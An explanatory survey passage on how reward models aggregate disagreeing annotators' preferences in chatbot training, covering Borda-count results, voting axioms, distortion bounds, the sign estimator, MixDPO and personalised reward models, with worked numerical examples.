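Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if it can give each answer any score and is fitted to unlimited data in which every pair is compared equally often. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its rivals.

The proof takes a few lines if we leave out the small penalty on large rewards that they add to make sure a solution exists. Maximum likelihood sets the rewards so that each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

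Σⱼ Λ(r(a) − r(j)) = Σⱼ p(a, j)

Here p(a, j) is the share of comparisons in which a beats j. We count a against itself as half a win so that every answer is compared with the same list of answers. The left side rises with r(a), so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher reward.

Ranking answers by their average win rate can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. If each pair is compared equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so B ranks first even though most annotators prefer A.

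| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | +0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest reward although 60% of annotators prefer A. If the 60% strongly prefer A and the other 40% hardly care which answer they get, A also has the highest mean utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward can rank answers in the wrong order even when the majority agrees with the mean utility on every pair.

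Without C in the comparisons, A would score 0.41 above B. Including C puts B above A, even though C is nobody's first choice. The fitted logit satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but its scores depend on which answers the developer asked people to compare.

Annotators can also gain by lying under a Borda count. If the 60% pretend that B is the worst answer, B's count falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

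Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling does rank answers by mean utility if people's deviations from the mean are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition fits random error better than tastes, because people are likely to disagree more about a joke than about a plain reply, and somebody who likes one joke will tend to like another.

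Annotators with similar tastes can still produce conflicting data if they follow different instructions. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. Siththaranjan's team trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 52.4% of the time, the model trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%. The combined model identified the more helpful answer almost as often as the helpfulness model (68.2% against 72.6%). Almost any compromise between the two goals would give results between those of the two single-goal models, so this is weak evidence for the Borda result in particular,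 but it does show that mixing two goals in one reward can leave a chatbot more open to misuse.

### When everybody agrees and the reward does not

A Borda count at least ranks one answer above another if everybody prefers it, because the preferred answer wins more comparisons. This requirement from voting theory is called *Pareto optimality*. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that it is no longer guaranteed when the reward has to be a linear function of fixed features. They also test a second requirement from voting theory, *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the reward to match the majority on every pair if some linear reward can do so. A linear reward fitted with the logit can violate both requirements, and so can one fitted with any of a broad class of other convex loss functions.

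Their proof uses six answers with two features each. Three of them, a, b and c, have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the others are near-copies of these. Three-quarters of annotators have tastes (0.25, 1) and rank the three a, b, c. The rest have tastes (−1, 0) and rank them c, b, a. The reward model that best fits these votes spaces the three rewards equally, which requires a coefficient of about 0.76 on the first feature and almost 0 on the second. The near-copy of c, c′, has features (−0.01, 0.005). The first group values c′ at 0.0025 above c and the second values it at 0.01 above, so every annotator prefers c′, but the pooled reward puts it about 0.0076 below c.

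The difference is tiny here and arguably matters little, but the example shows that a linear fit will depart from the annotators' unanimous preference on one pair when doing so improves the fit to others.

Fitting the reward to the majority's choice on each pair achieves majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule of this kind can guarantee Pareto optimality. They propose a rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that a linear reward could place there without overriding a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. The rule assumes that each annotator's ranking can be represented by a linear reward of their own.

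*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) cites a 2026 proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that more flexible rewards, polynomials of limited degree, fail as well. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that Pareto optimality returns if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, though majority consistency still fails. Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each answer's reward and keep the corrections as small as possible. New answers have no correction, so the deployed reward is only the linear part. On a dataset that records who made each comparison, it broke the two requirements about 16% less often than an ordinary logit.

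None of these results applies directly when the developer also trains the network that produces the features, because the reward is then no longer linear in a fixed set of features. Nobody has yet shown how often large reward models override unanimous preferences in practice.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

A better fitting method cannot solve the problem in general. People in the two-type population choose the answer 51.7% of the time, and so would people in a population where everyone valued it at 0.07 above the alternative. The mean utility is −0.5 in the first population and +0.07 in the second. If each person makes one anonymous comparison, the data from the two populations are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, no deterministic method can always rank answers by mean utility.

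In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much utility this can lose. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the probability of choosing one option over another is the logistic function of k times the difference in their utilities, with the same k for everyone. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest mean utility any policy could achieve to the mean utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the highest achievable mean utility.

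An example with k = 5 shows why some distortion is unavoidable. A minority of 19.9% value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The majority value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with any other, the minority choose it 99.3% of the time and the majority 37.8% of the time, so it wins exactly half of the comparisons overall. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly, so no method can identify the special answer. If there are many answers, any method will almost certainly pick an ordinary one, which has a mean utility of 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the special answer.

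Making the majority's preference ever weaker, and adjusting the size of the minority to match, gives the lower bound (k/2)·(1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)). Gölz and colleagues prove that the pooled reward's distortion is at most the square of this bound if the developer does not penalize moving away from the original model.

| k | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for the pooled reward |
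|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The distortion in the two-type example is fairly mild by this standard. If each person's less preferred option has a utility of 0, then k is 4 and the two options have mean utilities of 0.175 and 0.3, so choosing the wrong one gives a distortion of 1.7.

The penalty can make matters far worse. Suppose k is 10 and nearly everybody values answer c at 1, answer a at 0.1 and answer b at 0, while one person in 5,000 values only b. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because its few supporters almost always choose it. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the fitted reward is higher for b than for a. This does no harm while the language model can produce c. But if the original model almost never wrote c, the penalty keeps the trained model from writing it,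 and training pushes the model toward b, whose mean utility is about 500 times lower than a's. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with k. The example is contrived, since the comparisons have to involve c many thousands of times as often as a or b. The practical lesson is to collect comparisons on the kinds of answers the language model is likely to write.

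They also study Nash learning from human feedback, which does not fit a reward. Instead, it looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy within the allowed distance. They prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable level, with or without the penalty. This guarantee is about the worst case. In the two-type example, Nash learning would still choose the same answer as the pooled reward, because that answer wins 51.7% of comparisons.

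The same results are relevant to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to its visitors' votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model may not have the highest average utility to users, and that the ranking may depend on which models the site pairs most often.

### The sign estimator

Some assumption about how tastes vary is therefore necessary, and Aouad and colleagues assume symmetry. For any two answers, a person's utility difference must be as likely to fall a given distance above the population mean as below it. A mixed logit with normal coefficients meets this condition, but one with lognormal coefficients, such as those in the car and electricity studies, generally does not.

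If people's utility differences between two answers are distributed symmetrically around the mean, the answer with the higher mean utility gets most of the choices. Let t be the mean difference, first answer minus second, and let e be a person's deviation from it. That person chooses the first answer with probability Λ(t + e), where Λ is the logistic function. If t is 0, each person with deviation e has a counterpart with deviation −e, and their two probabilities average to one half. Raising t raises everyone's probability, so the first answer gets more than half of the choices exactly when t is positive.

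The sign estimator uses this fact by looking for a reward function that agrees with the annotators on as many comparisons as possible. It counts every misranked comparison equally, whereas the ordinary logit penalises a misranked pair more when the gap between the rewards is larger. With symmetric tastes and unlimited data, the resulting reward orders answers by mean utility. In the example with detail and humour, it would correctly give humour no weight.

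Finding the best reward is computationally hard in general, because the number of misranked comparisons changes in jumps as the reward varies. Aouad and colleagues replace this count with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training. Halving the error also takes roughly eight times as many comparisons.

They tested the method on simulated people. They chose 200 "digital twins", which are descriptions of real Americans based on long surveys, from a set of over 2,500. They then asked the language model GPT-4o-mini how likely each twin would be to prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs. They fitted a utility function with 2,880 features to each twin's responses, treated these functions as the truth, and generated choices from them. The angular error in the table is the angle between the estimated coefficients and the true average.

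| Spread of tastes around the mean | Angular error, single logit | Angular error, sign estimator | Disagreement with mean utility, single logit | Disagreement, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 63° | 42° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| About 3.5 times as large | 74° | 50° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The paper's summary rounds the first row to falls from 63° to 41° and from 12% to 8%. Aouad and colleagues did not make the twins' tastes symmetric, so the method tolerates some asymmetry. The angles remain large, but most of the error must lie in directions where real answers seldom differ. If answers differed equally in all directions, a 41° angle would mean disagreement on 23% of pairs.

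The evidence has two weak points. GPT-4o-mini supplied the twins' preferences, which may be more alike than those of the 200 people it imitated, or may differ from one another in ways theirs don't. The simulated choices also follow a logit exactly, and real annotators' choices may not.

The sign estimator gets the two-type example wrong. The answer wins 51.7% of comparisons, so the best ranking puts it first, as the pooled logit does. Preferences in this example are far from symmetric around the mean of −0.5, with deviations of +1.5 for 70% of people and −3.5 for 30%. The college applicants show the same pattern, with many people mildly on one side and a few strongly on the other. The method therefore corrects the logit's bias when preferences are symmetric around the mean, but it doesn't fix the Pell Grant problem.

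In voting theory, Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. The sign estimator does the same when every pair is compared equally often. Ge and colleagues found that Kemeny's rule can override a unanimous preference when the ranking must come from a linear reward, so the sign estimator can too.

### Is mean utility the right target?

Calling the pooled reward wrong assumes that it should have matched the mean utility. Aouad and colleagues justify this target with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that society does too, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Under these assumptions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities.

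The theorem concerns utilities that describe choices between gambles, but Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that theirs describe choices between definite outcomes. A larger problem is that a logit measures each person's utility relative to that person's own noise, so adding up these utilities treats everyone's noise as the same size, which the theorem doesn't justify.

In the two-type example, this assumption determines whether the pooled reward has the right sign. The 30% who value the answer at −4 may dislike it four times as much as the others like it, or they may care exactly as much as the others and answer with a quarter of the noise. In the second case, their utility in a common unit would be −1, the mean would be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the pooled reward would have the right sign. Both accounts predict the same choices on every menu, and unlike in the electricity customers' case, there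 is no price to serve as a common unit.

Gölz and colleagues face the same problem, since they assume that everyone has the same k and a utility scale from 0 to 1. Their lower bound is still a serious warning if some people care much more than others, but we cannot tell from comparisons alone whether they do.

A majority rule avoids the issue because it uses only the direction of each preference. Ge and colleagues argue that when people disagree because their values differ, and not because some have misjudged a fact, it makes more sense to ask whether a rule treats their preferences reasonably than to estimate a true utility. Under majority rule, nobody gains influence by answering more consistently or claiming to care more. But a majority with a slight preference can override a minority with a great deal at stake. Majority preferences can also form cycles, and then no reward function can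 agree with all of them.

The Borda count uses more information without comparing utilities between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when people choose without error, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile among all the answers, with each person using their own ranking. Everyone's scale therefore covers the same range, however strongly they feel. In the table with A, B and C, this favours B, which nobody ranks last, over A, which 40% rank last. A developer who wants a chatbot that few people object to may well prefer that result. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and using percentiles limits those people's influence. The drawbacks are that the result depends on which answers are compared and that people have an incentive to exaggerate.

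The best rule probably depends on what the annotators disagree about. For the tone of a reply, a majority or Borda rule seems fair, and a few people with strong feelings have no obvious right to decide for everyone else. For information about financial aid, the size of the benefit matters, and evidence about it has to come from outside the comparisons, such as data on who would lose the chance to go to college. In either case, it helps to record who made each comparison. Gölz and colleagues note that their impossibility result covers every method only when each person makes a single comparison, because with two or more a method can use how one person's choices are related.

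## Reward models that represent differences between annotators

A single reward gives a chatbot's developer one ranking of answers, even when annotators disagree. A mixed logit could instead estimate how the annotators' utilities vary, as it did for car buyers and electricity customers. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) adapted the mixed logit to chatbot training in *MixDPO*, short for Mixed Logit Direct Preference Optimization.

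### One ranking, held more or less firmly

MixDPO extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to avoid training a separate reward model. DPO takes the standard method's formula for the best policy, with its reward r and penalty weight γ, and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = γ · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

where π(y) is the trained model's probability of writing answer y and π₀(y) is the original model's. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. The probability that an annotator chooses y₁ over y₂ is then

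Λ(γ·h), where h = ln(π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂) / π₀(y₂))

and Λ is the logit curve. The developer adjusts the language model itself until these probabilities fit the comparisons. Suppose training has made the model 148 times as likely to write y₁ and 148 times less likely to write y₂. Then h is 10, and with the usual γ of 0.1, the formula implies that 73% of annotators choose y₁.

DPO uses the same γ for every comparison. MixDPO replaces it with a strength s that varies, and averages over its distribution f:

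P(y₁ over y₂) = ∫ Λ(s·h) f(s) ds

Imai and colleagues try two distributions for s, a lognormal and a gamma, and estimate their parameters while training the language model. For the lognormal, they average over 16 random draws, much as in the car study. The gamma version has an exact solution, an infinite series that they cut off after 1,000 terms. Training takes about 2% longer than DPO with the lognormal and about 10% longer with the gamma.

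Both distributions contain only positive numbers, so everyone in the model ranks answers the same way, though some hold the ranking more firmly than others. If h is 10, someone with a strength of 0.02 chooses y₁ 55% of the time, someone with 0.1 does so 73% of the time, and someone with 0.5 does so 99% of the time. Nobody chooses y₁ less than half the time. Personalising the chatbot with this model would therefore give everybody the same best answer. MixDPO also gets the sign wrong in the two-type example, where 51.7% of choices go to an answer with a negative mean utility.

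MixDPO is the chatbot version of the model in which only scale varies. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that it represents differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, but not differences in what they count as quality. They also cite McFadden and Train's approximation theorem, but MixDPO lacks the flexibility the theorem relies on because it has a single feature, whose coefficient is always positive.

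### How MixDPO performed

Imai and colleagues trained two small open models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on about 55,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. PRISM has over 1,500 annotators and includes conversations about values and controversial subjects. Community Alignment has 3,196 annotators from several cultures, though the tests used only its English portion. Anthropic HH, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, has about 115 annotators.

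GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's replies to 425 test prompts per dataset with replies from the same model before preference training. The table shows how often it chose the trained model's reply.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
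| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 11.2 percentage points is for the gamma version over DPO on PRISM with Pythia. Five of the twelve differences from DPO are statistically significant. Three of these are gains, all with Pythia, and two are losses of 11 and 17 points for the gamma version on Anthropic HH. In an appendix that gives different win rates for the same settings, the headline gain is only 5.3 points (from 58.7% to 64.0%).

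Imai and colleagues explain this pattern by saying that MixDPO helps when annotators differ and reduces to ordinary DPO when they don't. The losses on Anthropic HH don't fit this explanation, because a model that had reduced to DPO would have matched DPO's results. The losses may occur because γ in DPO both sets the strength of preferences and limits how far the trained model moves from the original. When MixDPO learns a lower average strength, as the gamma version did on Anthropic HH, it needs a larger h to fit the same choices, so the language model has to change more. The comparison included only DPO models with a γ of 0.1. Tuning DPO's γ for each dataset would show how much of the gains and losses comes from this effect.

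Averaging over strengths also changes how much each comparison influences training. Under DPO, a choice that strongly contradicts the model's current ranking has nearly the maximum influence. Under the gamma distribution that Imai and colleagues start from, such a choice has less than a third of that influence when the model favours the rejected answer by 50 in h. This helps if the choice was a mistake, but if it came from a minority who really prefer the answer they chose, MixDPO may give their preferences less weight than DPO does.

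Some evidence counts against this worry. On PRISM, MixDPO raised the average gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected answers for groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. But the gap can grow because the model has become more extreme, even if it ranks no more pairs correctly. It also isn't clear that learning the distribution matters. In the appendix, a lognormal distribution with fixed parameters won 63.5% of comparisons on PRISM with Pythia, and the learned one won 61.0% at the learning rate used in the main table.

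Imai and colleagues also propose the learned variance of s as a measure of how much annotators differ. This variance fell quickly on Anthropic HH and stayed higher on the two more diverse datasets. However, different strength distributions can fit the same choices. When 73% of people choose y₁, h could be 10 if everyone has a strength of 0.1, or 12.3 if half have a strength of 0.02 and half 0.18. When each prompt has only two answers, a flexible language model can produce either value of h, so the learned variance depends partly on how the network trains. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a similar scale but does not assume that it recovers the noise in people's judgements.

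### Letting the rankings differ

To represent people who want different things, the utilities themselves have to vary. A latent class model does this with a few types of annotator, each with its own reward or its own trained language model. Since nobody knows who belongs to which type, developers can use expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current models, use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each annotator belongs to each type.
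2. Refit each type's model to all the comparisons, weighting each annotator's by the probability that they belong to that type.

If two types of annotator are equally common, and an annotator's choices have a probability of 0.020 under the first type and 0.005 under the second, that annotator's comparisons count 80% towards the first type's model and 20% towards the second's. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a version of DPO by Chidambaram and colleagues that uses expectation-maximization (EM) to weight comparisons this way. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues object that EM is complicated and has no guarantees, and that the data identify the types only under additional assumptions.

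Variational preference learning replaces the short list of types with a continuous range. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe each person by a vector z, and the reward for an answer depends on both the answer and z. A neural network called the encoder takes a few comparisons by one person and outputs a normal distribution over that person's possible values of z. This resembles Revelt and Train's method for electricity customers. The prior over z is the mixing distribution, and the encoder learns to approximate the conditional distribution that they computed by weighting random draws. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to people's choices but penalises encoder outputs far from the prior, which shrinks the estimates towards the population.

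Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. In one dataset, two users rank four kinds of pet and disagree about the middle two. In the others, each user judges answers by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, using scores from the UltraFeedback dataset. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the user's choice. The middle column gives results for the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which estimates a spread of rewards for each answer but does not adapt to the user.

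| Simulated users | Single reward | Spread of rewards | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, only pairs the users disagree about | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two UltraFeedback users (GPT-2) | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Two UltraFeedback users (Llama-2-7B) | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| Four UltraFeedback users (GPT-2) | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

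The single reward scores about 50% for two users because Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the users agreed. On each remaining pair, any fixed ranking matches one user's choice and contradicts the other's. Real annotators agree on many pairs, so the gain from personalising would be smaller. The drop from 75% to 61% with four users suggests that a handful of comparisons may also be too few to infer the preferences of people who differ in more ways.

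They also found that the rewards had very different scales for different values of z. They solve this by replacing a person's reward for an answer with the predicted probability that the person would prefer it to another answer from the data, averaged over those other answers. This average always lies between 0 and 1 and is the answer's Borda count for that one person.

The encoder's uncertainty about z can be used to choose which questions to ask. Simulated robots adapted to a user with half as many questions when the comparisons were chosen to reveal the most about z. Poddar and colleagues suggest using the same technique for chatbots.

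### Adapting to somebody new

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, predict the choices of people unlike anyone in the training data. They use a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, which can learn a pattern from examples in its input without further training. The input lists some of a person's choices and then a new pair of answers, and the network predicts which answer the person will choose.

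They prove that a simple version of this network stays biased for some new people, however many of their choices it receives. The network codes each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by the difference between the two answers' features, averages the results, and applies a fixed linear rule to the average. Suppose the answers have a single feature, which always differs by 1 between them. For a person with taste coefficient θ, the average approaches tanh(θ/2) as the number of choices grows. This limit is 0.46 if θ is 1 and 0.96 if θ is 4. A rule that multiplies the average by 2.16 gives the correct coefficient for the person with θ = 1, but gives 2.1 for the person with θ = 4. The network predicts that the second person will choose the answer with the higher feature value 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%.

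Sun and colleagues' proof shows only that the fixed linear rule fails to extract θ from a person's binary choices. They conclude more broadly that adaptation is impossible from binary choices alone, even with expressive networks and unlimited data. But the choices do contain the information, because an ordinary logit fitted to enough of one person's choices recovers θ.

The proposed remedy is to record how long people take to decide. It uses a model in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the utility difference d, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. The average choice is then tanh(d/2) and the average time is tanh(d/2)/(2d). Dividing the first by the second gives 2d, so a linear rule is enough.

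Adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for simulated people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%, for people like those in the training data. The real data came from 42 people who each made 60 to 200 choices between gambles over two foods. Response times raised accuracy for people left out of training from 58.1% to 60.5% with four example choices, and from 63.1% to 70.5% with sixteen.

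The food experiment is an easier problem than adapting to a chatbot user, because the features were each participant's own ratings of the foods. The network had to learn how a person turns ratings into choices, but the ratings already showed which foods the person liked. With chatbots, the time an annotator takes to choose also depends on the length of the answers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

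### What one comparison per person leaves open

Every method that lets rankings differ between annotators needs data that can show those differences. Suppose 60% of annotators choose answer A over answer B. Each annotator may choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of them may always choose A while the rest always choose B. As with the indifferent and divided commuters, one answer per person cannot distinguish the two populations, but repeated answers from each person can.

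Someone who chooses A 60% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, whereas everyone in the divided population repeats their answer.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) count A as +1 and B as −1, and define persistent disagreement as the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. It equals twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person gives different answers when asked twice. Two different people disagree 48% of the time in both populations. One person asked twice gives different answers 48% of the time in the first population and never in the second, so persistent disagreement is 0 in the first and 0.96 in the second.

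Some annotators may also have no preference and pick an answer only because the form requires one. A "no preference" button can detect this, but repeated questions cannot do so reliably, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Population | Choices of A | Same answer when asked twice | Would press "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 60% | 100% | 0% |
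| 20% always choose A, 80% prefer A on half of occasions and B on the others | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A, 80% have no preference and guess | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Saravanan and colleagues suggest a different response for each population: averaging out the noise in the first, personalising in the second, and asking for more information or withholding judgement when many people have no preference. In their simulations, anonymous choices hardly helped to choose among these responses, and only combining repeated questions with a "no preference" option reliably identified all three. The calculations assume that a person's two answers are independent once their tastes are fixed, but real annotators may remember their first answer, which would make disagreement look more persistent than it is.

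One choice per household was enough in the car study because its model described every vehicle by a short list of features. A reward model that can give any answer any score lacks that structure. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that the comparisons then determine only the share of people who prefer one answer to another for each prompt. Shirali and colleagues extend Siththaranjan's impossibility result for mean utility to any continuous curve that links utilities to choices. They also show that the usual kinds of estimator cannot recover even the variance of people's utility differences.

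### Linked comparisons and choices among three

Two comparisons by the same person are enough to estimate this variance approximately, and they need not be about the same pair. Shirali and colleagues train a network to predict the probability that one person makes two given choices. When they enter the same pair twice, the network predicts the probability that a person would repeat their answer, so nobody has to be asked the same question twice. They estimate the variance from this probability and use that estimate to correct DPO.

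The correction accounts for how widely tastes are spread but not for whether they are lopsided. In the two-type example, the pooled reward is +0.07 and the mean utility is −0.5. Training with the correction, starting from zero, would settle at about +0.12, which is even further from the mean utility.

More complete data allow an exact solution. Suppose one annotator of every type judges each pair, and the types are equally common. If the utility differences are d₁, d₂ and so on, the odds that everyone chooses the first answer rather than everyone choosing the second are

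[Λ(d₁)·Λ(d₂)·…] / [Λ(−d₁)·Λ(−d₂)·…] = exp(d₁ + d₂ + …)

because Λ(d)/Λ(−d) = exp(d). A logit fitted only to the unanimous pairs therefore recovers the sum of the utilities, and so the average. In a test with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text, this raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

The method discards most of the data. A panel of ten that matched the two-type example, with seven members at +1 and three at −4, would be unanimous on about one in 10,000 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any rule that trains the language model directly and reaches the right policy must discard every pair the types disagree about. They suggest instead fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the models, which uses all the comparisons.

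Choices among three answers provide another kind of evidence. Suppose half of a population ranks the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Choices between any two answers split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. But when people choose among all three, nobody in the divided population picks B, whereas a third of an indifferent population would.

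*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that rankings of three or more answers are necessary to identify the distribution of preferences. This is true when each person makes only one comparison, but one person's comparisons of A with B, B with C and A with C contain much the same information as a ranking. Rankings of three are not always sufficient either. If all six possible rankings are equally common and each person always gives the same one, collecting one ranking per person produces the same data as if everyone were indifferent. Distinguishing the two cases would require asking the same people more than once.

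Developers may not need the whole distribution if they only want to know which answer has the higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues note that the distribution is often unidentifiable, and their sign estimator does not require it. The distribution matters when a system will treat people differently.

### Using the estimated distribution

The most direct use of these reward models is personalisation. If 60% of users always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, a chatbot that gives everyone A satisfies 60% of them, while one that first asks each user which they prefer can satisfy them all. If instead every user has the same 60% chance of choosing A, asking is useless, because a user's answer doesn't help predict their next choice.

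A system can also offer several answers and let the user pick. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how often a user will prefer the best of k answers to a single answer from any rival model. They prove that the highest rate a developer can guarantee in general is k/(k + 1), which is 67% with two answers and 90% with nine.

The guarantee comes from a game with k + 1 players. Each player submits an answer, and the player whose answer the user likes best wins. If all of them use the same strategy, each wins with probability 1/(k + 1). If that strategy is an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching, so a rival who faces k answers drawn from it wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

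Extra answers help little after standard training because it tends to settle on what the majority prefers. If 51% of users prefer A and 49% prefer B, a model trained to win a majority writes A every time, so the other 49% don't get B even in a set of ten answers. A model that writes each answer half the time will include both in a set of ten 99.8% of the time. To find the right mix, however, the developer has to know what people would choose from a larger set. Pairwise shares do not determine this, as the example with A, B and C shows.

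When everyone must get the same answer, a developer may want to protect the group that fares worst. Sun and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues that trains a compromise policy for this purpose. One rule is to choose the answer whose lowest utility in any group is highest. This requires comparing utility levels between groups, which can't be inferred from each group's choices alone. Suppose one group values A at 2 and B at 0, and another values A at 0 and B at 1. Adding 5 to both of the second group's utilities makes the rule pick A, while adding 5 to both of the first group's instead makes it pick B, even though neither change affects the choices that either group makes.

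Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' utilities avoid this problem. A developer can therefore give a disadvantaged group extra weight. To protect whichever group is worst off, the developer must first decide what counts as zero utility for every group. One option is to assign zero to the original model's answer and protect the group that gains least relative to it. Comparing the groups' gains still requires a common unit of utility, which cannot be inferred from their choices.

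## Choosers with biases and false beliefs

The models so far treat every departure from a person's best option as random. Random errors average out over many choices, but people also repeat the same mistake, and a choice model will fit a repeated mistake as a taste. For example, if someone smokes every day and wishes they could quit, a logit fitted to a month of their choices would predict the next month well and give smoking a high utility.

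### A walk past the donut store

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) studied such mistakes on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice ignores the nearer donut branch and takes the shortest route to the café, but on the way she passes the second branch, turns off and eats donuts.

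They explain her walk with hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its utility. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting and then regretted.

Suppose that donuts give Alice 8 on arrival and −7 one step later, for a total of 1, while the café gives her 5 on arrival. The two donut branches are three and four steps from her door, and the café is six steps away. The table shows the discounted values when k is 1.

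| | Nearer donut branch | Second donut branch | Vegetarian café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At her door | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| One step from the second branch | – | 1.67 | 1.25 |

Alice leaves home wanting to go to the café but changes her mind outside the donut store. Evans and colleagues call her a Naive planner because she does not foresee this. If she does this every day, an analyst who records only where she eats will estimate an infinite preference for donuts, although the café gives her 4 more units of utility in total.

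Beth has the same tastes and discounting as Alice, but she is a Sophisticated planner, who knows that she would give in. A detour that avoids the second branch takes seven steps. At the door, this makes the café worth 0.63 to her, slightly more than the nearer donut branch, so she takes the detour and eats at the café. A mixed logit fitted to Alice's and Beth's lunches would yield different estimates of their tastes.

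### Inferring tastes, beliefs and planning together

To avoid this error, Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer the utilities together with the strength of discounting, the amount of noise, the type of planner, and the person's beliefs about which restaurants are open. They start with uniform priors over limited ranges and compute the probability of the observed route for every combination of values on a grid.

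A whole route is much more informative than a meal. With the other numbers fixed and no noise, Alice's walk is possible only if the café is worth between 4.2 and 6.7 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer donut branch, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second one.

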